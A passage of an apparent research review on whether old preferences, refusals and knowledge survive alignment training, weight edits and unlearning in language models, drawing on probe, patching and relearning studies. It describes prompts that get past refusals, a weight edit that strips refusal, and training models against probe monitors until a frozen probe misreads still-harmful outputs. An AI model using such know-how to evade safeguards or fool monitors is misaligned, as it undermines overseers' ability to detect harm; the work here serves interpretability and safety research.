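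A follow-up by Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation was incomplete. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another, to give the original model the trained model's average activations for the toxic vectors. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those vectors, this should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity, but it produced only 2.5% to 24% of it across four models. The rest came from small changes spread over all the neurons in the feed-forward layers, with about half of them pushing towards toxicity and half away from it. The return of toxicity in GPT-2 therefore shows that the vectors can still produce toxic text when amplified, but not that DPO worked by avoiding them.

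Neither study looked for a leftover preference. A model must recognise toxic text to avoid it, so a toxicity probe should keep working whether or not the model still favours such text anywhere in its layers. To find a leftover preference, a researcher would have to show that the trained model's activations still rank the toxic continuation above the harmless one.

An earlier leaning sometimes survives preference training and remains visible in the output. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score replies the way people would. They had the models score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama to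 words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the base models' word probabilities. The training apparently did not suppress this leaning, perhaps because few of the human preferences had any bearing on it.

### Judgments that a model declines to give

Alignment training also teaches models to refuse certain questions, such as what the average IQ in a given occupation is. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tested whether a probe can still read the answers from the activations of three small chat models, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Each group had about a dozen numerical questions,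 such as a country's homicide rate or the percentage of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, but the study was only about which number the model would give.

To find out, they used prompts that got past the refusals and recorded the number in each reply. They then gave the model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and saved the activations at the last token. They trained a ridge regression, the same kind of probe used for utilities, to predict the recorded number from those activations. The sentence doesn't mention IQ or crime, so the probe could use only the model's general representation of, say, plumbers.

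For Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between the predictions and the model's answers was around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, though many were still about 0.6. Countries were the easiest group to predict, with correlations above 0.8 for average IQ in all three models. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer using the same held-out examples they used for scoring.

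Gemma-2-9B refused 80% of the questions about the IQ of people in an occupation and all of those about substance abuse, but only 10% of those about the percentage of women and none about yearly income. Some of the results therefore mostly concern answers the model gives freely.

The probes did much worse on political leaders and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models' answers may have varied too much, or that the models may not represent these attributes linearly. A shortage of examples can't explain the result for political leaders, who were the largest group. The three models are fairly small and may know little about most of the leaders of 177 countries. The failure on invented people is somewhat reassuring. A model can't have learned an invented person's income from its training data, so if the probes had predicted those answers well, their success on countries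 and occupations would have been harder to trust.

They also tested frozen probes, which they fitted to the base models' activations and answers and then applied unchanged to the chat models. This was possible because base models answer such questions without any special prompting. On many questions, the frozen probes predicted a chat model's answers about as well as probes fitted to the chat model itself. On others they did significantly worse, especially for political leaders and invented people, though the probes fitted to the chat models had often failed there too. Where the frozen probes worked, alignment training seems to have left the relevant directions largely unchanged.

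In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) similarly found that the direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in base and chat models, but the direction for refusal differed and transferred poorly. This would make sense if alignment training added a way to refuse without reorganising the model's knowledge.

However, Shrivastava and Holtzman don't compare their probes with a text encoder. An encoder could probably predict from the names alone which occupations a language model would associate with high IQ, or which countries with long lives. A probe for a country's IQ could also do well by tracking the country's wealth. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it looks, for both the base model's probe and the chat model's.

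The better evidence that a chat model can still make these judgments is that it makes them when a prompt gets past the refusal. It is less clear whether the judgment was there beforehand or the model made up a number on the spot. The probes usually did better on activations from the prompt that had produced the answer than on activations from the neutral sentence. For one type of prompt, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. The researchers acknowledge that the models may be confabulating, but they later call the improvement surprisingly small and take its small size as a sign that the prompts uncover existing beliefs. An increase of more than 0.1 in nearly every case seems too large to dismiss as small.

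### Whether the model uses the withheld judgments

According to the paper's abstract, the models "actively" use this information. To support the claim, Shrivastava and Holtzman had the chat models compare 15,000 random pairs of occupations for each question, such as which has the higher average IQ. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model, to turn the choices into a score for each occupation, then checked whether the probe's predictions ranked the occupations similarly. For Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlations exceeded 0.7 for IQ and for the percentage of women. The base model's probes had also transferred best on these two questions.

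This shows only that two ways of asking the model about the same thing give similar answers, and that a probe can predict both. Suppose the model stores no estimate of an occupation's IQ, but works one out from the typical level of schooling when prompted. The direct answers and the comparisons would still agree, and a probe that reads schooling from the neutral sentence would predict both.

The researchers didn't steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether its comparisons change, which they would have to do to show that the model uses what the probe reads. They write that their interest wasn't in whether the representations can be manipulated. The test matters because a probe can be very accurate and still fail at steering, as Gilg and colleagues' probe did on Qwen.

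The comparisons are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because Shrivastava and Holtzman asked about IQ openly and needed another prompt to get past refusals. They worry that a model might give worse career advice to someone whose occupation it associates with low IQ, but the comparisons don't show that a withheld judgment affects answers to harmless questions.

### Moral judgments before and after alignment

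In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared 23 open models, including base, chat and safety-filter versions. They used crowdsourced judgments of everyday actions and gave each action ten scores, one for each moral category, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. If an annotator rated an action as very immoral, placed it under harm and estimated agreement at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, its harm score was 0.75 and the other nine were zero.

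Linear probes recovered little of this. In the best layer of the best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they explained an average of 26% of the variance across the ten categories (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.51), with a high of 34% for care and harm. Probe performance across layers was broadly similar in base and aligned versions of the same model, which suggests that alignment training did little to change how readable these categories are.

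The probes were meant to predict human judgments rather than the models' own, so the result doesn't tell us whether any of a model's earlier moral judgments survived. The low scores may also be due as much to the data as to the models, because each judgment came from a single annotator, and no probe can predict one person's quirks from the text of an action. Two models can also have similar layer profiles even if they encode the categories along different directions.

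Li and colleagues then used DPO to teach four models the annotators' judgments. The models' accuracy in judging actions as good, bad or neutral quickly rose to between 69% and 78%. The researchers also measured the correlation between how similar actions were in the models' activations and how similar they were in the human judgments. It started at about 0.05 and hardly changed. A different method, which trained the activations directly to match the human similarities, raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28 but had little effect on the models' judgments.

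They conclude that a model can learn to give the intended moral answers without reorganising its moral concepts. That may well be right, but the measure would miss many relevant changes because it averages over every layer and depends on the whole activation vector. If DPO had changed the judgments along one direction out of thousands, a linear probe could easily find the change while the overall similarities stayed almost the same.

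### Features that change their role

The base model's probes transfer only if a direction means roughly the same thing before and after training. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check this. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, here 100 of 65,536. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Python code.

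The base models' dictionaries also worked well on the chat models. Reconstructions were about 7% to 8% worse, mostly because of the switch to chat text rather than the switch to the chat model. But the two models often used different features for the same token. On the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, Galichin and colleagues found that the number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model activates 100 features and they share 40, the ratio is 40/160, or 0.25.

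They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes which inputs activate them. For example, they found the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B that responded most to harmful requests as opposed to harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. Safe replies to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

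Part of that difference may come from the prompts. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, but base models have no such template, so the researchers used a line break instead. The autoencoder may also exaggerate small changes, because it keeps only the 100 strongest features and a slight shift can change which ones it keeps.

If features drift this way, a direction could survive an edit but respond to different options afterwards. Showing that an old preference survives therefore requires showing that the direction gives the same readings as before for the same options, not only that it still exists or affects the output.

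### How a withheld judgment differs from a changed preference

Refusal training teaches a model not to answer a question about the average IQ of plumbers, but unlike a preference edit, it never teaches the model the opposite judgment. If a model preferred $5,000 to a kayak, refusal training would stop it from saying so, while a preference edit would make it choose the kayak.

A judgment that a model is trained to withhold is probably much more likely to survive than one it is trained to reverse. If the model only has to refuse, nothing in the training conflicts with its old estimate. After a preference edit, the model has to produce a new ranking, and overwriting the old one may be the easiest way to do that. Shrivastava and Holtzman's results make it plausible that training can block an answer and leave the underlying judgment intact, but they provide little evidence about what happens when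 training reverses the judgment. The DPO experiments on toxicity are closer to that case, since they rewarded the model for reversing its choice between two continuations.

The same materials would allow a better test. Gemma-2-9B mostly ranks occupations by percentage of women without refusing, so a researcher could train it to reverse that ranking and then apply the base model's probe to the neutral sentences. If the probe's scores correlated positively with the old answers, that would point to blocking. A negative correlation would point to re-use of the old direction.

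## How long old representations last as training continues

Most studies of fine-tuned models probe them once, after training has finished. An old preference that is still readable at that point may be permanent, or a longer run might have erased it. Researchers have to continue training the model and measure it repeatedly to find out which.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the networks on an artificial language with a known grammar, so they knew what hidden structure a network had to represent and could remove part of it.

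### A grammar with removable synonyms

The grammar builds a sentence from the top down, starting with one hidden symbol. It replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, until it reaches the visible tokens. Each symbol can be replaced by any of several pairs, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so each sentence has only one possible derivation.

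Here is an invented miniature with two levels:

```
symbol     kept rule     deleted rule
X          P Q           Q Q
Y          Q P           P P
P          a b           c d
Q          b a           d c
```

With all the rules available, X can become any of eight strings, including "abba", "cdba" and "baba". Without the rules in the right-hand column, X can only become "abba" and Y can only become "baab". Fine-tuning a network on those two sentences doesn't reward it for writing "cd". But if the network still parses "cd" as P, it can predict that Q comes next and continue with "ba", as it would after "ab".

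The main experiment used a grammar with four levels, 24 symbols at each level and six synonyms per symbol. Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar for a million steps, then deleted three of each symbol's six synonyms and fine-tuned the network for up to ten million more steps. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and nothing explicitly penalised the deleted ones.

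To measure behaviour, the researchers had the network write sentences and calculated the share of symbols it expanded with a deleted rule. That share soon fell from half to almost zero.

To measure what remained inside the network, the researchers took a sentence written with kept rules, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, and compared the network's final activations for the two versions. A similarity of 1 means the network treats the synonyms as the same. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the network had stopped writing the deleted rules. It fell only after orders of magnitude more training steps, towards the value for two pairs with different meanings.

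They also fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint to identify a hidden symbol. They trained it only on sentences that used kept rules and tested it on sentences where the symbol used a deleted rule. Its accuracy fell just as slowly. However, this probe can succeed only if the network encodes both synonyms in the same way. If the network came to encode "cd" differently, the probe would fail, even though a different probe might still read P from that encoding.

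The better evidence of a real loss is that the network became less able to use the deleted rules. For a long time, it predicted kept continuations almost perfectly from contexts that contained deleted rules. Late in fine-tuning, these predictions got worse, and when Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sentence containing deleted rules, it increasingly wrote second halves that didn't fit.

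Before that stage, such prompts didn't bring the old behaviour back. The network processed the deleted rules correctly in the first half but wrote nearly all of the second half with kept ones. So even when a representation is intact, a suggestive prompt may not revive the behaviour once associated with it.

### Why the behaviour changes first

The fast timescale depends on how much the correct predictions change. In the full grammar, a token has about six possible partners in its pair, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, it has three, each with probability 1/3. Each of the six probabilities has to change by 1/6, which gives the network a strong and consistent signal.

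Rules higher in the grammar affect a given token less directly, so their signal is weaker. Luo and colleagues estimate that the time to suppress a rule grows as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of synonyms kept and ℓ is the rule's level. With three synonyms kept, the top-level rules should take about five times as long to disappear as the bottom ones, and the measured curves fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues derive the estimate by assuming that only a linear readout changes while the features beneath it stay fixed. This assumption works for the bottom level, but a linearised version of the network suppressed higher-level rules more slowly than the real one, so the features must adapt somewhat even in the early phase.

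Training provides no comparable signal for erasing the network's representations of the deleted rules. The rules never appear in the new data, so on average training neither preserves nor erases these representations. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow fading to noise, because each batch also moves the weights in a partly random direction.

Their optimiser, Adam, makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate η. After t steps, updates that all point the same way move a weight by about ηt, while random ones move it by about η√t. To move a weight by a distance D therefore takes

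D/η steps with a consistent signal, and (D/η)² steps with noise.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take 10 times as many steps and fading 100 times as many. Runs at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, fitted this prediction. The ratio of fading time to suppression time, which Luo and colleagues describe only as orders of magnitude, therefore grows as the learning rate falls.

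Another test stopped the training from further lowering the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations faded just as before, so continued suppression of those tokens didn't cause the fading.

Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed the fading of the old representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, sped up the fading when training was long enough for the decay to take effect. This takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.01, that is about ten million steps, far longer than most fine-tuning. Neither intervention changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared.

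### Forgetting French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter network trained on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then trained it on English alone, and the share of French in its output dropped well before step 100.

One experiment tested whether the network could still understand French by comparing its activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with most of its words shuffled. If the activations are similar, the network no longer registers what the word order means. The similarity began to rise only after about 100 training steps.

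Retraining on both languages gave a matching result. When retraining started from step 100, the network regained its French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards it needed nearly as much training as a network that had only learned English. Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning test lacked this comparison with a control network.

The relearning results for the artificial grammar are less clear. In a single run, the model took longer to relearn the deleted rules the longer it had been fine-tuned, even while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1. Part of the delay came from undoing the suppression, so slow relearning does not reliably show that a representation is gone.

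The slow stage in the language experiment was also not very slow. A hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the text in the network's original training. English and Turkish gave similar results. But in the only test on models of practical size, Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use one code-formatting style, and found the two timescales only in limited cases.

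### Short and long preference edits

If preferences behave like these grammar rules, a short edit should change a model's choices but leave the old utilities readable, and a frozen probe might still recover them. With a longer edit, even a refitted probe should gradually stop recovering them, long after the choices have stopped changing.

Most published preference edits use short training runs. The run that trained Qwen to be sadistic made one pass through 1,485 examples, which is about 93 steps if the batch size was 16. Large models also usually train at low learning rates, which should widen the gap between the two stages. The activation penalty in the citizen-assembly edit may have had an effect similar to the pull towards the original weights.

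But Luo and colleagues only narrowed the training data, which, like refusal training, doesn't contradict anything the network had learned. A preference edit repeatedly trains the network to rank the same options in a new order, so the gradient could overwrite the old utilities on the fast timescale.

One of their smaller experiments comes closer to this, replacing all the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones. The network's predictions first got worse, becoming about as accurate as those of a network that knew only the levels below, and then it slowly learned the new rules. Their internal measure tracked only the new grammar, so it doesn't show whether the old rules were still readable.

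The learning-rate result suggests a way, apparently untried, to tell whether noise erodes the old utilities or the edit overwrites them while teaching the new choices. A researcher could run the same edit at two learning rates, save checkpoints, and refit a probe for the old utilities at each one, with the usual text baseline. The curves from the two runs should line up when plotted against η²t if noise erodes the utilities, and against ηt, as the choices themselves do, if the edit overwrites them.

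### A weight edit that outlasted its effect

Behaviour can also come back while the change that suppressed it stays in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights so that they would stop refusing harmful requests. They first found a direction d, scaled to length 1, that separates activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then changed the matrices W that write to the activations:

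W′ = W − a·dd′W

where d′ is d written as a row and a sets the strength. With a = 1, as in the three Llama models, the matrices can no longer write anything along d. A similar edit with a plus sign strengthened a direction for brief answers.

Glass and colleagues then put the edited models through ordinary further training, either supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These are the averages:

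| | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised training removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, and RLHF removed 2%. RLHF also used different data, a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps, so the difference may not be due to the training method. Roughly 260 of the 262,144 supervised examples (about 0.1%) were refusals. The dataset had no comparable examples encouraging long answers, and three of the five models kept their brevity in full.

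To measure how much of the edit the training had reversed, Glass and colleagues calculated

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²

where E is the change in the weights made by the edit, U is the change made by the later training, and ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that the training cancelled the edit exactly. Over 20 runs, the average was 0.0009 and the highest value was 0.0079. A second measure, of how much of the weights' original strength along d had returned, averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. Neither the edit's near-complete survival nor its slight erosion said much about behaviour, since the correlation between recovery in the weights and recovery in behaviour was only 0.23 and not statistically significant.

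These figures are less surprising given how little the training changed the weights. In the supervised runs on refusal, its changes along d were only about 2% as large as the original weights along d. Even if all of those changes had directly reversed the edit, they could have restored very little of what it removed. It is more surprising that such small changes brought back so much refusal. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment, behaviour changed a lot while the weights barely changed.

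So a change can persist in the weights without determining what the model does. Like this edit, old preferences could leave a trace that remains after they stop influencing the model's choices.

It is unclear how refusal came back. The models may have kept most of the mechanism for refusing and needed only a few examples to reconnect it, in which case the edit had only suppressed refusal. They may also have learned to refuse afresh. Glass and colleagues didn't identify how the models produced the new refusals or test whether removing d again would stop them. They also didn't train a model that had never learned to refuse on the same 260 examples, which would have shown how much refusal the examples alone can teach.

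In SOLAR-10.7B, supervised training removed about three quarters of the edit's effect on refusal, measured against the unedited model after the same training. The edited model refused 62% of harmful prompts after training, while the unedited model refused 79%. The recovery looks complete only if the 62% is compared with the original model's 60%, measured before the edit and the training.

### Training aimed at the representation

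All of this training targeted the models' outputs. Training can also target the activations directly, as in PARS, which is designed to make decoders fail. If such training doesn't remove a representation, an ordinary preference edit seems even less likely to.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B. They fitted linear probes to detect when the model was writing a toxic reply. For each of 10,000 prompts they then generated five replies, and used DPO to favour the least toxic over the most toxic. Either a separate text classifier or the probes decided which was which. After training, they checked some probes that they had fitted beforehand but kept out of the training, and fitted new ones from scratch:

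| Judge of toxicity | Toxic replies | AUC, earlier probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Training against probes reduced this rate, and new probes could still detect toxicity. Wehner and Fritz also tried supervised training on toxic comments with a penalty on the probe's score. That probe's AUC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, while a new probe reached 0.973.

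The exception is DPO with the text classifier, where the new probes reached only 0.770. Training probably did not remove the representation, because the earlier probes still reached 0.866 on the same model, and a new probe with enough data should do at least as well as an old one. With only 11% of replies toxic, 500 examples include about 55 toxic ones, which may have been too few for the new probes to learn from. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and warn that the results are noisy.

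*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which researchers trained Mistral-7B and a Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed to produce activations that a probe would classify as harmless. They froze the probe in one version, updated it after each training step in another, and discarded it each time and fitted a new one in the third.

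With a frozen probe, the training objective fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests, and their harmful usefulness score stayed above 0.40. Updating the probe made the models much less harmful, and refitting it from scratch worked about as well. The models rarely refused, though. Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled. With Qwen3-14B and probes for dishonesty, updating a single linear probe raised an honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and the replies stayed coherent.

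After each of the three kinds of training, a new linear probe still separated harmful text from harmless text with an AUC between 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the original Llama. Training against a set of 16 nonlinear probes lowered the AUC slightly, to between 0.84 and 0.87.

This is good evidence that the concept of harmfulness survived but, as with the earlier toxicity probes, little evidence about whether a preference for harmful replies did. The training only required the model's own replies to fall on the harmless side of the probe, which is a weaker requirement than the one in PARS. It never required the model to represent harmful and harmless text in the same way.

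### Drift or removal

The frozen probe in that experiment failed because the activations for harmful and harmless replies shifted in the same direction, until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed threshold. The two kinds of reply were still separable. A uniform shift like this breaks a yes-or-no classifier but preserves rankings, so it wouldn't prevent a frozen probe from recovering old utilities.

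The probes that the researchers kept updating or refitting also rotated, by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions. Much of a large angle may come from how loosely the data determine a probe, rather than from changes in the model, because probes for the same thing can differ a great deal even on a single unchanged model. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of 500 examples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

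Other kinds of drift do damage rankings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the accuracy of frozen probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, however. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the earlier and later versions of a model and fitted an affine map between the two sets of activations, which restored the old probes' accuracy in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so the activations had also stretched or skewed. The probes that Tsatsos carried over from base models to their successors needed no such correction, which suggests that the amount of damage depends heavily on the training.

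Dingeto also describes a case that looks more like removal. After a model was trained to bring its activations closer to an imperfect reconstruction of them, even newly fitted probes lost accuracy, though the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. Some of it could have survived in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss, but a rotation or other invertible linear change would not explain the result.

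In many real cases, refitting a probe will recover only part of the lost accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7-billion-weight Olmo model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes that read which task the prompt had assigned to which name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't separate rotation from lost information, since a refitted probe can also do worse because the same information has become harder to learn from a limited sample.

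Dingeto's correction could be useful for testing preference edits. A researcher with both the original and the edited model could fit the map on ordinary text unrelated to the options, then apply the old utility probe through it. Unlike a refitted probe, the map isn't fitted to the old utilities, so it can't relearn the old ranking. The result would still need to be compared with a text baseline, as with any frozen probe. If the corrected probe beat that baseline where the uncorrected one had failed, the edit would have moved the representation of the old preferences without removing it.

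## Whether a leftover preference still affects choices

Even if a probe recovered the old utilities much better from an edited model than from its twin, the edited model's later layers might never use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same warning about probes in general.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show that a probe can read a value that has no effect on the output. The network adds three single-digit numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and doesn't depend on the others. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9.

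*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, in controlled tests on synthetic data, that a probe could extract a property from a trained network with high accuracy even when the network's task didn't require it. To learn whether a leftover preference still affects a model's choices, a researcher has to change the activations, or train the model a little further, and see what happens to those choices. Researchers have developed these tests mostly on knowledge that models were trained to forget.

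### Restoring parts of the original model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which parts of a network produce the effect of unlearning. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using DPO and a version of GradDiff. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers at once, and measured how far the output moved back towards the original model's:

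recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores for the next 30 tokens.

Restoring the fixed vectors that the feed-forward layers add to the activations gave a recovery score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients that scale those vectors in just the last two or three layers gave a score of 0.8 or more, and restoring both the coefficients and the attention outputs gave over 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it.

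Restoring the coefficients would probably produce high scores even in a network that had lost the knowledge. The coefficients come from the original model reading the same question, so they already contain its answer, and they enter the network just before the output. The near-zero score for the fixed vectors is more informative, but it mainly shows that fine-tuning barely changed them. A vector that makes "kayak" a more likely next word is useful in any sentence about kayaks, so a preference edit should leave it intact whether or not it removes the old preference.

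Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran into a similar problem with image classifiers. They tested 12 unlearning methods on a network that had to forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to that class, then changed each feature in the unlearned network:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

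A factor of 1 would restore the original value. With a factor of 10, a feature that had fallen from 1.0 to 0.2 ends up at 8.2.

After this treatment, a network that had unlearned birds by training on random labels went from recognising no birds to recognising all of them. Jang and colleagues interpret such recoveries as a sign of suppression. But they also tested a network that had general pretraining and then learned only the other nine classes. Its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer, which they attribute to bird features left over from pretraining. Pretraining could have taught the network what birds look like, but not which of its ten outputs stands for them, so the restoration itself probably accounts for part of the result.

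The only method to score 0% at every layer resets some layers of the network. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. However, a network would also score 0% if its later layers could no longer use the old features, even if its earlier layers still computed them.

### Copying activations into the original model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original one. The original model can still turn the knowledge into an answer, so the test doesn't need a trained probe. But they replace activations only at the positions where the model predicts the answer, and the original model might get the answer from other positions. Their baseline is a third model trained only on the retain set.

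They give the original model a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability that the model assigns to the key words of the answer. They then copy in one layer's activations from the retain-only model and measure the drop, D₁. Copying from the unlearned model gives a second drop, D₂. The share of the knowledge erased at that layer is

erasure = D₂ / D₁, limited to between 0 and 1

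The final score averages this over all layers where D₁ exceeds 0.05, giving each layer a weight of D₁.

In one example, the answer is "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the retain-only model lower the answer's log-probability by 1.299, which cuts the average probability of each token to about 27% of its former value. Activations from the unlearned model lower it by only 0.299, which leaves about 74%. The erasure at that layer is therefore 0.23, and the score across layers is 0.209. Under the logit lens, which uses a fixed output matrix, the same example scores 0.801 and layers 7 to 13 count as fully erased. Unlearning apparently changed how those layers encode the answer, but the original model's later layers could still process the new encoding.

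Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 small Llama models, half of which had been trained on the forget set. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens, and the best threshold was 0.77. The researchers then ranked eight unlearning methods by the best version of each, and only two of those versions scored above 0.77.

The scores also depend on what the model learns to say instead of the old answer. Training the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.251, using DPO to favour "I don't know" over the old answer scored 0.686, and training the model towards plausible alternative answers scored 0.816. A preference edit is most like the last method, because it teaches the model a different choice. This supports the earlier suspicion that a reversed judgment is less likely to survive than a withheld one, though the methods also differ in their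 training settings.

The same design would work for a preference edit. A researcher could show the original model a choice between $5,000 and a kayak and copy in the edited model's activations. If the original model still chose the money, but chose the kayak when given a twin's activations, then the edited model's activations would still contain the old preference in a form that a network can use, which is close to the definition of suppression. This result wouldn't show that the edited model itself uses the old preference, because the later layers that process the copied activations belong to the original model.

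Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, ran a similar test on a base model, Llama-3.2-1B, and its chat version. On 80 pairs of replies, copying middle-layer activations from the chat model into the base model raised the likelihood of the reply that people preferred. If alignment training had only blocked the base model's leanings in later layers, the base model should have kept its old leaning even with the copied activations. Copying in the other direction changed little, so the chat model's later layers seem to favour the new replies as well. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of small models and the score adds up log-probabilities over whole replies, which may differ in length.

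### Retraining on some of the old answers

Relearning tests don't require knowing where or how the network stores something. But as in the PARS tests, retraining can teach the model the answers from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reduce this risk by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them.

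Under a strict definition of removal, a model's weights after unlearning should not depend on what it had originally learned. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model would have learned that date instead, but after perfect unlearning its weights should look no different. Similarly, a model that started with the opposite preferences should be indistinguishable after the same edit. A researcher could test this by giving two copies of a model opposite random preferences, training both towards the same new ones, and checking whether anything still distinguishes them.

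In the main experiments, Deeb and Roger used three methods, including RMU, to make Llama-3-8B unlearn multiple-choice facts. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. On facts from the model's original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure includes lucky guesses, so it can overstate how much knowledge returned. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores would put the recovered knowledge at about 79%.

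The results were different for random birthdays that the model had learned in extra fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly all the information about them. With RMU, the third method, the recovery rate was still high. Recently implanted preferences may likewise be easier to erase than those from pretraining, which matters for the proposal to implant random preferences and then edit them away.

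Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught it birthdays by training the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. A preference study could suppress a preference in the same way, and any proposed test should be able to detect it.

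Preferences rarely meet the condition that learning some answers doesn't help with others. If retraining teaches a model to refuse requests for ransomware again, it will probably refuse requests for phishing too, whether or not it still has its old preferences. Comparing the edited model with a twin solves this problem. Both models would receive the same retraining on some of the old choices, and the result would count as evidence of a leftover preference only if the old choices returned faster in the edited model than in the twin.

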